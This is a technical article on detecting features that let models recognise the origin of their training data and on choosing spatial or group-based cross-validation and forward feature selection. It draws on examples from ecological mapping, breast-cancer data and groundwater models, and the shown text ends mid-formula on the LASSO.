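# Detecting features that let a model recognise where its training data came from

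## What makes a feature an identifier of place or source

Every training sample has an origin, such as a field plot, a hospital, a website, an author or a particular year. Some of the variables that describe a sample also identify its origin, alone or in combination. A model can use them to predict the labels each origin had in the training data. Its scores then stay high on other samples from the same origins but fall on samples from new ones. Environmental scientists, who often have to predict for places nobody has surveyed, have a procedure for finding such variables. People who work with medical images or text face the same problem with hospitals, datasets and authors.

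Suppose an ecologist wants to map plant species richness and has counts from thirty field plots. The plots form a clustered sample, with ten around each of three research stations and tens of kilometres of unsurveyed land between the stations. Each plot holds around 12 species near the western station (at about 8.0° east), around 30 near the middle one (8.4°) and around 18 near the eastern one (9.0°). The ecologist trains a model to predict these counts, using rainfall, temperature, elevation and longitude as predictors.

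A decision tree is a model made of yes-or-no questions about the predictors. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that best separates high counts from low ones. Here it only needs to check whether the longitude is below 8.2° and, if not, whether it is below 8.7°. Each cluster then has its own leaf, and the tree predicts the average count in that leaf, which is almost perfectly right for the thirty plots. Its predictions between the clusters are useless. It predicts 12 species for a site at 8.19° and 30 for a site a kilometre or two further east, whatever grows there, because it placed the boundary halfway between two clusters, where there were no plots. Rainfall might have worked as well as longitude, because with only three clusters, any predictor whose values don't overlap between clusters will separate the plots.

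Most environmental mappers use a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of such trees. Each tree is trained on a random draw of the samples, and each of its questions uses a predictor chosen from a random few. Averaging makes the predictions more stable, but every tree's samples still come from the same three clusters. The boundaries can still appear as straight lines on the finished map. *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications* (Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues, 2019) found such lines when mapping land cover around a German research forest. The paper points to similar lines in other groups' maps of rainfall, mud content and seabirds off the Canadian coast, and attributes them to the use of latitude and longitude as predictors.

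Leaving out coordinates may not stop a model from recognising where its training data came from. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, mapped plant species richness across South America from clustered plots, using only climate variables and elevation. Their random forest explained 71% of the variation in richness when tested on randomly chosen plots, but 47% when the test plots were about as far from the training plots as most of the continent is. Part of that gap arises because it is harder to predict far from any observation, but part may come from what they call "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's unintended signals.

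The wider machine-learning literature calls a rule of this kind a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons always in the other two. The network learned only the shapes' positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: the outline of the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the position. The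 researchers wanted the network to use the outline, but they could only find out which rule it had learned by using a test set built differently from the training set.

### Kinds of identifier-like feature

Like longitude, a record number is an explicit identifier, but it tends to be overlooked because nobody expects it to predict anything. In the KDD Cup of 2008, a data-mining competition, Siemens supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had breast cancer. Entrants had to identify the cancers using 117 unexplained measurements of suspicious spots in breast images. The winning team (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008, *Breast Cancer Identification*) noticed that the patient numbers fell into three separate ranges. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer. The rate was 1% among the 414 between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% among the 1,044 above 4,000,000. The organisers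 later explained that they had combined cases from different periods to obtain more cancers. One of the competition's tasks was to list patients who were certainly healthy. The team's rankings reached a cancer patient within about 200 names without the patient number, but only after about 1,100 with it. The patient number would not help a radiologist at a hospital with a different numbering system.

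A spatial proxy indicates location indirectly. Elevation becomes one when only one cluster of plots lies on high ground, and Meyer and colleagues warn about any variable that is "unique to a certain spatial cluster". Some mappers also use the distance from each site to the corners of the map. The distances to two neighbouring corners locate a site as exactly as latitude and longitude do.

Ordinary features can also identify a source together when none of them would alone. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the 117 measurements did this. They trained a simple classifier to guess the range of a patient's number from the measurements, using only non-cancerous spots so that differences in cancer rates could not help. It recognised patients in the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and those numbered above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75. (AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random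 member of a group above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5.) Deleting the patient number would therefore have left much of the information about source in the data, perhaps because the machines were calibrated differently.

Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, tested the same possibility more directly. They trained a single neural network to predict weekly groundwater levels in 108 German wells from the weather. To let the network distinguish the wells, they added 18 fixed descriptors of each site, covering geology, soil, topography, land cover and climate. In another version, they replaced the descriptors with 18 random whole numbers between 0 and 9. A further version received nine summaries of the well's own past levels. The scores below are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no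 better than always predicting the average level. They include the corrections from *Corrigendum to "On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models"* (Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda, 2025), published because the original code had attached descriptors to the wrong wells in the test on unseen wells.

| What the network received besides the weather | Later years at wells in the training data | Wells absent from training |
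|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental descriptors | 0.821 | 0.711 |
| 18 random integers | 0.822 | 0.687 |
| 9 summaries of the well's past levels | 0.823 | 0.800 |
| Nothing | 0.735 | 0.732 |

At wells seen in training, the network predicted no better with real geology and soil descriptors than with random integers. Heudorfer and colleagues concluded that it was using the descriptors "merely as unique identifiers". At unfamiliar wells, it scored slightly lower with the environmental descriptors than with no descriptors at all. It scored slightly higher with them than with random integers, but the difference was well within the spread between repeated training runs, which went from about 0.64 to 0.76 for the environmental version. The network is not the whole cause of this failure, because summaries of past water levels did improve its predictions at unfamiliar wells. But those summaries exist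 only where someone has already been measuring, so they don't help with mapping the ground between wells.

In 2025, *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* by Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz reported a milder result from a larger dataset. The study compared river-flow models for 531 American catchments with and without 27 physical descriptors of each catchment. The descriptors helped a good deal at catchments in the training data, but only a little of that advantage remained at new ones. The researchers' explanation is that a network can exploit the exact combination of values at a place in its training data without understanding what the values mean.

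An embedding, the vector of numbers a trained network uses to represent an input, can also identify a place or source. *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) describes a river-flow model that replaces each site's physical attributes with an embedding learned during training. At known sites, the median efficiency was 0.73 with either the attributes or the embeddings and 0.59 with neither, so using a pure identifier did not lower the median. The method cannot make predictions for a river with no flow records, because it has no embedding for that river.

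Unlike this embedding, most are computed afresh for each new image or text, so they exist for new places too. They may still carry location. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from satellite embeddings, using models that do not take coordinates as an explicit input. They chose solar farms because the panels look much alike everywhere. One of the models, AlphaEarth, condenses a year of satellite data about each 10-metre square into 64 numbers. A linear model using AlphaEarth's embeddings missed by 180 km on average, compared with 392 km for the same method applied to the raw satellite measurements at the centre of each farm, and 1,350 km for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since 231 of the farms are in Spain and a fixed guess in the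 middle of Spain would come much closer. The comparison with raw measurements is more informative, and suggests that location is easier to read from the embedding than from the image.

### Measuring spatial autocorrelation

Coordinates, elevation and rainfall all tend to have similar values at nearby places. This tendency is spatial autocorrelation. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, defines it for a pair of locations as the expected product of the variable's values at the two, divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the values are deviations from the mean, this is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to one variable at two places. The best-known summary for a whole map is Moran's I:

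$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of places, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the values at places $i$ and $j$, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean over all places. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the degree to which $i$ and $j$ count as neighbours. In the simplest scheme it is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, including a place paired with itself. $W$ is the sum of all the weights. The product in the numerator is positive when the values at two neighbouring places are on the same side of the mean and negative when they are on opposite sides.

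If six plots in a line have the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and only adjacent plots are neighbours, the mean is 3 and the deviations are −2, −2, −2, 2, 2, 2. The five adjacent pairs have products 4, 4, −4, 4 and 4, which add up to 12. The double sum counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 24 and $W$ is 10. The squared deviations also add up to 24, so $I = (6/10)\times(24/24) = 0.6$. If the values alternate instead, as 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, every adjacent product is −4, the numerator is −40, and $I = (6/10)\times(-40/24) = -1$. The baseline for both results is the average of $I$ over all ways of shuffling the values among the plots, which is $-1/(N-1)$, or −0.2 for six plots.

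Moran's I depends on which plots count as neighbours. If plots two steps apart also count, the value for the first pattern drops from 0.6 to 0.33. The values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which change along the line exactly as longitude does, also give 0.6 when only adjacent plots count. Moran's I measures how smoothly a variable changes in space, and its calculation does not use the labels.

A variogram plots half the average squared difference between two samples against the distance between them. The curve usually rises and then levels off. The distance at which it levels off is called the range, and beyond it, samples that are closer together are no more alike than samples farther apart.

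### Recovery, reliance and failure

An identifier-like feature does harm when anyone can recover the data's origin from it, the model relies on it to recognise that origin, and this reliance fails where people will use the model.

The solar-farm experiment tested only whether location could be recovered. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model for any other task, so their 180 km result does not show whether a crop or forest classifier built on the same embeddings would use location. The evidence from the 117 breast-image measurements is similarly limited. Perlich and colleagues felt confident that every entrant's cancer score was too high, because any reasonable model could infer the patient group and with it the cancer rate. That is plausible, but they measured recovery of the group, not whether cancer models used it. Adding the patient-number range to the measurements raised their cancer-detection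 score only from 0.0834 to 0.0882. This small gain could mean either that the measurements already supplied most of the useful information in the patient number or that the source mattered little for that task.

The random integer codes contain no information except which well is which, so the model must have relied on well identity to raise its score from 0.735 to 0.822 at familiar wells. Whether that reliance fails depends on how the model is used. A water authority that wants forecasts for those same 108 wells would do worse without the codes, so they are a sensible input. For an authority that wants levels at new sites, the codes are a shortcut that lowers the score to 0.687.

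A feature that identifies where data came from can also carry information that applies elsewhere. Old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains tends to survive on high, steep ground far from roads. Elevation, slope and road distance vary smoothly in space, so a model could use them to recognise particular valleys, but they also affect whether the trees were ever logged. Distance to the corner of a map has no such effect, though its Moran's I might be as high as that of road distance. Rolf notes more generally that a model can exploit spatial structure but can also come to depend on it too heavily.

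Both may happen within one set of features. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) started with terrain and road distance in those mountains and added either satellite embeddings or conventional satellite measurements. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a model with no skill would get 0.21 here and a perfect one 1. When they tested on separate blocks of forest, embeddings from a model called TESSERA beat the conventional measurements by 0.08. When they also removed all training data within 10 km of the test block, the lead shrank to 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.11. Even with that buffer, each kind of satellite data improved on terrain and roads alone by 0.21 to 0.25. Most of the benefit of satellite data therefore remained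 when the training forest was at least 10 km away, but the embeddings' extra advantage may have depended on having training forest nearby.

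## Choosing a test that holds out whole places or sources

An identifier-like feature can improve predictions at familiar places and worsen them at new ones, as the random integers did in the groundwater network. Anyone screening features must therefore first choose a test that imitates the intended use. Flaws in that test will affect every screen that compares validation scores, including the forward feature selection that environmental mappers use.

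Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, give the general rule that the test data should resemble the new cases the model will meet, and the training data in each round should resemble the full dataset used to train the final model. A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model on its own future patients can test it on its most recent patients, but a company that sells the model to other hospitals has to hold out whole hospitals.

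### Ways of dividing the data

Cross-validation divides the samples into groups called folds. The analyst trains a model on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. In random cross-validation, the analyst assigns samples to folds at random. If the ecologist with thirty plots uses ten random folds of three plots each, the training data for every held-out plot still includes at least seven of the nine other plots from its station. The rule that uses longitude to identify the station therefore passes this test almost perfectly.

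Spatial designs hold out neighbouring samples together. The simplest divides the study area into a grid and holds out one square, or block, at a time. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, point out two weaknesses of this design. Grid lines don't follow rivers and mountains, so a block can group unrelated places, and a sample at the edge of a block may have a training sample just across the line. Clustering the samples by position usually gives more sensible boundaries. Adding a buffer keeps training samples away from test samples by removing any within a set distance. Mahoney and colleagues compared these designs on 100 simulated landscapes, using random forests with three informative predictors and four useless ones. Designs that held out neighbouring samples together and put a buffer around them gave the best estimates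 of performance.

Buffers shrink the training set, which can itself lower the score. Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, suggest deleting the same number of training samples at random to see how far the score drops. In their Finnish soil and forestry data, that drop was negligible compared with the drop from deleting neighbouring samples. Ordinary cross-validation gave estimates up to 40% more optimistic than the buffered version.

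Leave-one-group-out validation uses boundaries already recorded in the data, such as hospitals, authors, websites or years. It is the easiest design to apply to non-spatial data, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as a group. If two hospitals share a scanner model and a reporting template, holding out one may leave many of the features that identify it in the training data.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

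Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of test can matter in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used a random forest model to predict forest biomass, the weight of trees above ground per hectare, from nine satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil. Their biomass data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in 113 central African logging concessions. They averaged the data over squares 1 km across and removed unreliable squares, which left 28,225.

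With ten random folds, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. The researchers then grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across. They chose that size because biomass values were correlated up to about 120 km apart. When they held out one cluster at a time, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the average biomass everywhere would have given an error of 82 tonnes, so the 36 predictors reduced the error only slightly in a new cluster.

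In a further test, the researchers held out single squares and removed all training squares within a buffer, which they widened in steps from 0 to 150 km. R² fell from 0.50 without a buffer to about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. They used only test squares whose predictor values stayed within the range of the training data at the widest buffer, so the decline does not come simply from values outside that range, although some combinations of values may still have been new.

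Results from two more models point to the cause. A random forest given only the coordinates did about as well as the full model at every buffer distance. Another, trained to predict the coordinates from the environmental and satellite variables, missed by about 25 km. Those variables could therefore be used to estimate location, and the biomass model failed far from its training data. These results strongly suggest that the biomass model relied on location, because predictors that governed biomass should still have been of some use at 100 km unless their relationship with biomass changes from region to region. This is still an inference, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

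Ploton and colleagues also reanalysed the data behind a global map of soil nematodes, which had a reported R² of 0.86 in cross-validation with random folds. A model using only coordinates reached an R² of 0.80.

### The dispute over map accuracy

A year later, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argued that tests like these misjudge maps. They define the accuracy of a map by its errors over all its cells, for example as the root mean squared error:

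$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{z}(s_i)-z(s_i)\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cells, and $\hat{z}(s_i)$ and $z(s_i)$ are the predicted and true values in cell $i$. Nobody can measure every cell, but a surveyor can visit a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Some sampled cells will lie next to training plots, but this does no harm because some of the map does too. The estimate is unbiased no matter how similar neighbouring values are.

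Wadoux and colleagues compared the methods on an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, estimated its error in several ways and compared each estimate with the true error over the whole map. They did this 500 times each for evenly spaced, random and clustered training cells. A separate random sample gave unbiased estimates throughout. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for evenly spaced and random training cells but underestimated the error for clustered ones. Both spatial methods, copied from Ploton and colleagues, overestimated the error, and the buffered one did so severely in every case.

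Much of this pessimism comes from the size of the buffer, whose 350 km radius was slightly more than the distance over which biomass was correlated. With 500 training cells scattered at random over the mapped area, the average map cell is only about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffered test therefore measured predictions made more than ten times as far from the training data as the average prediction on the map.

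Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, replied that probability samples hardly exist for global maps. Mapmakers usually merge whatever field data they can find, and those data are concentrated in Europe and North America, around the most-studied sites. Without a probability sample, Meyer and Pebesma argue, the folds should recreate the situations the model faces when it fills in the map. This also answers an objection from Wadoux and colleagues, who saw no way for spatial cross-validation to make test samples independent of training samples without forcing the model to extrapolate. Meyer and Pebesma's folds aim to match the mapping task rather than to make the samples independent, so the test should require extrapolation if the map does.

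The two camps agree that a probability sample is best, that random folds work when the training points are spread randomly over the map, and that random folds overstate the model's accuracy when the points are clustered. Rolf adds that they are partly measuring different things, since one side wants the average error of a finished map and the other often wants to know how a model will do in new regions. They still disagree about whether any form of spatial cross-validation can be trusted when there is no probability sample.

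Someone screening features can use either route to expose an identifier. If the ecologist could survey a random sample of sites across the whole region, many would fall between the stations, where the longitude rule fails.

### Matching the folds to the map

Milà, Meyer, Pebesma and a colleague turned the idea of imitating the prediction task into a method in 2022. Nearest neighbour distance matching (NNDM) tests one sample at a time and removes some of its neighbours from training. It chooses the removals so that, over all the tests, the distances from test samples to their nearest training samples are distributed like the distances from map cells to theirs. This takes one model per sample, which is slow. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted it to a small number of folds, $k$. With 4,000 strongly clustered samples and ten folds, their version cut the computing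 time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm measures the distance from each training sample to its nearest fellow sample, and from each map cell to its nearest training sample. If a statistical test does not show that the first set of distances is shorter, the algorithm returns random folds and stops.
2. Otherwise it groups the training samples by their coordinates into $q$ clusters. It tries up to 100 values of $q$, from $k$ up to the number of samples.
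3. For each $q$, it merges the clusters into $k$ folds. It lines the clusters up along the direction in which the samples are most spread out and puts neighbouring clusters into different folds.
4. It scores each candidate set of folds by how badly its distances match those of the map, and keeps the set with the smallest mismatch.

The mismatch is the Wasserstein statistic:

$$W=\int \left|\hat{G}^{*}_{j}(r)-\hat{G}_{ij}(r)\right|dr$$

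$\hat{G}^{*}_{j}(r)$ is the share of test samples that have a training sample within distance $r$, and $\hat{G}_{ij}(r)$ is the share of map cells that do. For two lists of equal length, $W$ is the average difference between values in the same position after both lists are sorted.

Suppose the ecologist's western and middle stations are 30 km apart, the middle and eastern ones 40 km apart, and neighbouring plots at a station about 1 km apart. Six typical map cells lie 1, 3, 8, 14, 30 and 40 km from the nearest plot. The table shows three ways of making folds, with two typical plots from each station.

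| Folds | Distances from test plots to nearest training plot (km) | $W$ (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15.0 |
| One whole station at a time | 30, 30, 30, 30, 40, 40 | 17.3 |
| Eastern station whole, the other two split | 1, 1, 1, 1, 40, 40 | 5.3 |

For this map, random folds make the task too easy and holding out whole stations makes it too hard. The mixed folds come closest, but no folds can test predictions at 8 or 14 km, because no two plots are 8 or 14 km apart. If the ecologist only wanted predictions for a fourth station 40 km away, holding out whole stations would fit best, because every relevant distance would be 40 km.

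Linnenbrink and colleagues tested kNNDM on an invented species-suitability map of the Iberian Peninsula, for which they knew the true errors. It gave reasonably reliable estimates for every sampling pattern. Estimates were more accurate when $W$ was smaller, and $W$ explained at least 60% of the variation in accuracy. In a second test, on European forest biomass, $W$ explained only 28%, and kNNDM was too optimistic for strongly clustered samples. They recommend at least ten folds for evenly or randomly spread samples but only four or five for severely clustered ones, because more folds make it harder to keep large clusters whole.

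kNNDM has a limitation that matters for screening features. Its purpose is to estimate a map's accuracy, and in 2024 its developers still listed its effect on feature selection as a question for future work. It also matches geographical distances, for which hospitals and authors have no obvious equivalent.

The most recent paper, *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026), proposes the name "prediction-domain adaptive evaluation" for methods that fit the test to the map, including a scheme by Brenning and Suesse that reweights the test results instead of rearranging the folds. The researchers repeated the Amazon experiment with kNNDM and four patterns of training cells: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a separate region. kNNDM gave reliable estimates for the first three, but every form of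 cross-validation they tried overestimated the model's accuracy for the last, because the model had to predict under conditions that no fold contained.

### Whether new places resemble the training data

A validation score applies only to places like those in the test. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma proposed a way to mark out such places, which they call the area of applicability. It starts from a dissimilarity index for each new place $k$:

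$$DI_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar{d}}$$

The numerator $d_k$ is the distance between the new place and the most similar training sample, measured in predictor values rather than on the ground. The denominator $\bar{d}$ is the average such distance within the training data. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, explains that the cut-off is the 75th percentile of the index in the training data plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of the training values runs from 0.2 to 0.4, the cut-off is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, and a new place with an index of 0.9 is outside.

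The index for a training sample depends on the folds, because it compares the sample only with those available for training when it was held out. Random folds leave very similar samples in training, so they give a low cut-off and a small area. A high score from random folds may therefore be accurate inside that area, which can be a small part of the map.

A place can fall inside the area and still get a bad prediction. Two forests may have the same rainfall, slope and satellite reflectance even though only one has been logged. The check compares predictor values, so it cannot show whether the predictors relate to the outcome in the same way in both places.

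Comparing predictor values at the training sites with those across the whole prediction area can reveal problems that cross-validation misses. In *Urban climate regressions require representative monitoring networks* (Bosch, Brandi and colleagues, 2026), three kinds of model predicted air temperature differences across Zurich from buildings, trees and terrain. Trained on the city's four reference weather stations, all three had a cross-validated R² of about 0.79. But 32% of the city lay further towards the forested, hilly end of the range than any of the stations, and no station covered the most densely built districts. The models predicted a temperature range of only 1.7 to 2.4 °C across the city, compared with 4.1 to 5.2 °C after training that included 117 low-cost sensors as well.

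### How many groups a verdict needs

Four stations are also too few to judge a predictor. In the four-station linear model for Zurich, more tree cover within 500 m was associated with warmer air. When all the sensors were included, tree cover within 100 m had a cooling effect, and the model no longer used tree cover within 500 m. Bosch and colleagues concluded that the stations' positions had determined which predictors entered the model and the signs of their coefficients.

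A sign test shows how severe this limit is. Suppose an analyst trains a model with and without a suspect feature and counts the held-out groups in which removing it helps. If the feature made no difference, each group would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance that all $G$ groups agree, in either direction, is then

$$p_{\min}=2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{G}$$

With five groups, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign test can give is 0.0625, so the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the effect has the same direction in every group. With six groups, the p-value can reach 0.031, but only if all six effects have the same direction.

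| Held-out groups | $p$ if all agree | $p$ if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The ecologist has three groups, no matter how many plots each station contains. Splitting each station in half would give six folds, but the data would still come from only three places. A paired t-test can give a smaller $p$ with five groups because it uses the size of each difference, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are too few to check this.

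Even the values in the table are somewhat optimistic. Hornung and colleagues warn that scores from different folds are not independent, because the models share most of their training data, so tests and confidence intervals based on them are hard to get right. Testing many features adds to the problem. If twenty features that make no difference are each tested on six groups, an average of 0.6 of them will still get a unanimous result by chance.

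Selecting features also leaves fewer groups to work with. An analyst who tries many predictor sets and reports the best cross-validation score will overstate how well the final model works, so Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend a separate test set, split off in the same way as the folds. Someone with six hospitals who sets one aside has five left for choosing features, and can no longer get a p-value below 0.0625.

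## Selecting predictors by their performance at unseen locations

Folds that imitate the intended use can also guide the choice of predictors. Suppose the ecologist wants predictions for a fourth station, and therefore holds out one whole station at a time. Without the western plots, a tree that uses longitude learns only the boundary between the other two stations. It puts the western plots on the middle station's side and predicts 30 species, where the true number is about 12. Without the middle plots it predicts 12 instead of 30, and without the eastern plots 30 instead of 18. The root mean squared error, in species, is

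$$\sqrt{\frac{18^2+18^2+12^2}{3}}\approx 16.2$$

If the ecologist ignored longitude and always predicted the average of the other two stations, the error would be only 11.2, so a search that compares predictors by their error at held-out stations would reject longitude. The same search on random folds would probably choose it first, because longitude was an almost perfect predictor there.

### Forward feature selection

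CAST, a free package for the statistical software R, automates such a search. CAST's *Forward feature selection*, the manual page for the function, describes these steps:

1. Train a model on every possible pair of predictors and score each model by cross-validation.
2. Keep the best pair.
3. Add each remaining predictor to the current set in turn, and score each enlarged set on the same folds.
4. If the best enlarged set beats the current one, keep it and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

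The analyst supplies the folds, so the same code can select predictors for new places, new years or new hospitals. Selecting predictors by their performance at unseen locations predates CAST. Pohjankukka and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Le Rest and colleagues chose variables by leaving out one sample at a time together with its neighbours. They compared this with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Spatial autocorrelation caused the criterion to select misleading variables, and leaving out the neighbours prevented this.

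With 16 predictors, the search starts by testing 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. If every predictor is eventually selected, later rounds test 14 more sets, then 13, and so on down to 1, which adds 105. The search therefore tests at most 225 sets, and with 20 folds it trains at most 4,500 models. Testing all 65,535 possible sets would mean training about 1.3 million models. CAST also offers this exhaustive search, described in its version history as "very slow but very reliable".

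The quicker search can miss predictors that help only in combination. Colling's *Feature Selection with Blocked Cross-Validation* gives the example of a species whose range depends on elevation and rainfall together, although neither predicts it alone. Starting the search with pairs of predictors catches this case, but not a combination of three. CAST therefore lets the analyst start with triples, or continue after a round in which no added predictor helped.

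To avoid adding predictors for trivial gains, a further option accepts a larger set only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the score, which is the standard deviation across folds divided by the square root of the number of folds. If Kappa, a classification score, had a standard deviation of 0.2 across 20 blocks, the standard error would be about 0.045, and a gain of 0.01 would be too small to justify adding a predictor.

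### Two maps of a German forest

Meyer and colleagues tried the procedure on two mapping tasks in their 2019 study of the Marburg Open Forest. The first was to classify every square metre of an aerial photograph covering about 3 by 2.5 km into ten types of land cover, such as beech, spruce, road and water. They drew 364 polygons around areas whose type they knew, which gave about 185,000 training pixels. Of the 16 predictors, eleven described colour and texture in the photograph. The others were elevation, slope, aspect (the direction a slope faces), latitude and longitude.

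The researchers compared random folds with 20 spatial blocks, and kept all the pixels of a polygon in the same block. They scored the models by Kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pixels that the model classifies correctly and $p_e$ is the share it would get right by chance. A model that classifies 70% of pixels correctly, where chance would give 40%, has a Kappa of 0.5.

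| Selection method | Predictors kept | Kappa on random folds | Kappa in held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Recursive elimination | All 16 | above 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Forward, random folds | Latitude, longitude, elevation, aspect | above 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Forward, spatial blocks | Some colour and texture measures, slope | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Selection on random folds discarded every measurement taken from the photograph. The resulting model still scored above 0.99 on random folds, because each held-out pixel had neighbours from its own polygon in the training data and the model could match it to them by position alone. It did little better than chance in new blocks. Selection on spatial blocks dropped latitude, longitude and elevation, and the resulting model relied mainly on colour.

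The second task was to predict the leaf area index, roughly the number of layers of leaves above the ground. Meyer and colleagues used 824 pixels, each 10 m wide, from 11 separate circles of forest. The true values came from laser scans taken from an aircraft. The 15 predictors were ten satellite bands and the same five measures of terrain and location. The researchers held out one circle at a time. In the table, the first two error columns show the root mean squared error averaged over the folds, and the last two columns show scores computed from the pooled predictions for all held-out circles.

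| Selection method | Error, random folds | Error, held-out circles | Pooled error, held-out circles | Pooled R², held-out circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.58 |
| Recursive elimination | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Forward, random folds | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.80 | 0.58 |
| Forward, spatial folds | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.63 |

Forward selection on random folds kept elevation, longitude, latitude, aspect, slope and two satellite bands. On spatial folds it kept only four satellite bands, two of which made little difference. The spatial search tested 105 pairs of predictors and then rounds of 13, 12 and 11 larger sets. Over the 11 folds this took 1,551 models, far fewer than the maximum.

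Selecting predictors on random folds gave a slightly lower error than using every predictor when errors were averaged over folds (1.23 against 1.25), but a higher error on the pooled predictions (1.80 against 1.75). Meyer and colleagues trust the pooled figures more, because leaf area varies little within a circle. Some of the error would remain whichever predictors were chosen, because one circle had denser foliage than all the others and a random forest cannot predict values above those in its training data.

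The maps differed much more than the scores. With all 16 predictors, the land-cover map had a straight boundary between beech forest and grassland where the photograph showed none. It misclassified a patch of forest in the south-east as grassland and low-lying fields in the north as water, and it showed a round stand of Douglas fir on the highest ground. Selection on random folds made the straight lines more obvious. After selection on spatial blocks, the lines disappeared and the map followed the detail of the photograph. The leaf-area maps had a similar but fainter line between higher values in the west and lower values in the east, which disappeared once the coordinates were removed.

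### Why recursive elimination keeps misleading predictors

Recursive feature elimination trains a model on all predictors, ranks them by importance, discards the least important and repeats with the rest. Cross-validation then determines how many to keep. Even when Meyer and colleagues used the spatial folds for this cross-validation, the method kept all 16 predictors for land cover and discarded only the blue band for leaf area.

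The elimination failed because the spatial folds are used only to choose where to cut the ranking, and the ranking comes from inside the random forest. The forest measures a predictor's importance on the pixels left out of each tree's random sample. Most of those pixels have neighbours from their own polygon in the sample, so a predictor that identifies the polygon gets a high importance score. Latitude, longitude and elevation ranked highest in both tasks. Elimination removes the lowest-ranked predictors first, so it would have discarded nearly all the colour measures before testing a set without coordinates.

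A backward search that rescored every removal on held-out blocks would avoid this fault, but it could miss the benefit of removing several predictors together. If latitude, longitude and elevation all identify the same polygons, removing any one of them may change the score little, because the other two remain. Forward selection starts with two predictors, so it does test sets with none of the three.

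The LASSO, a widely used form of linear regression, has a weakness similar to that of recursive elimination. It chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

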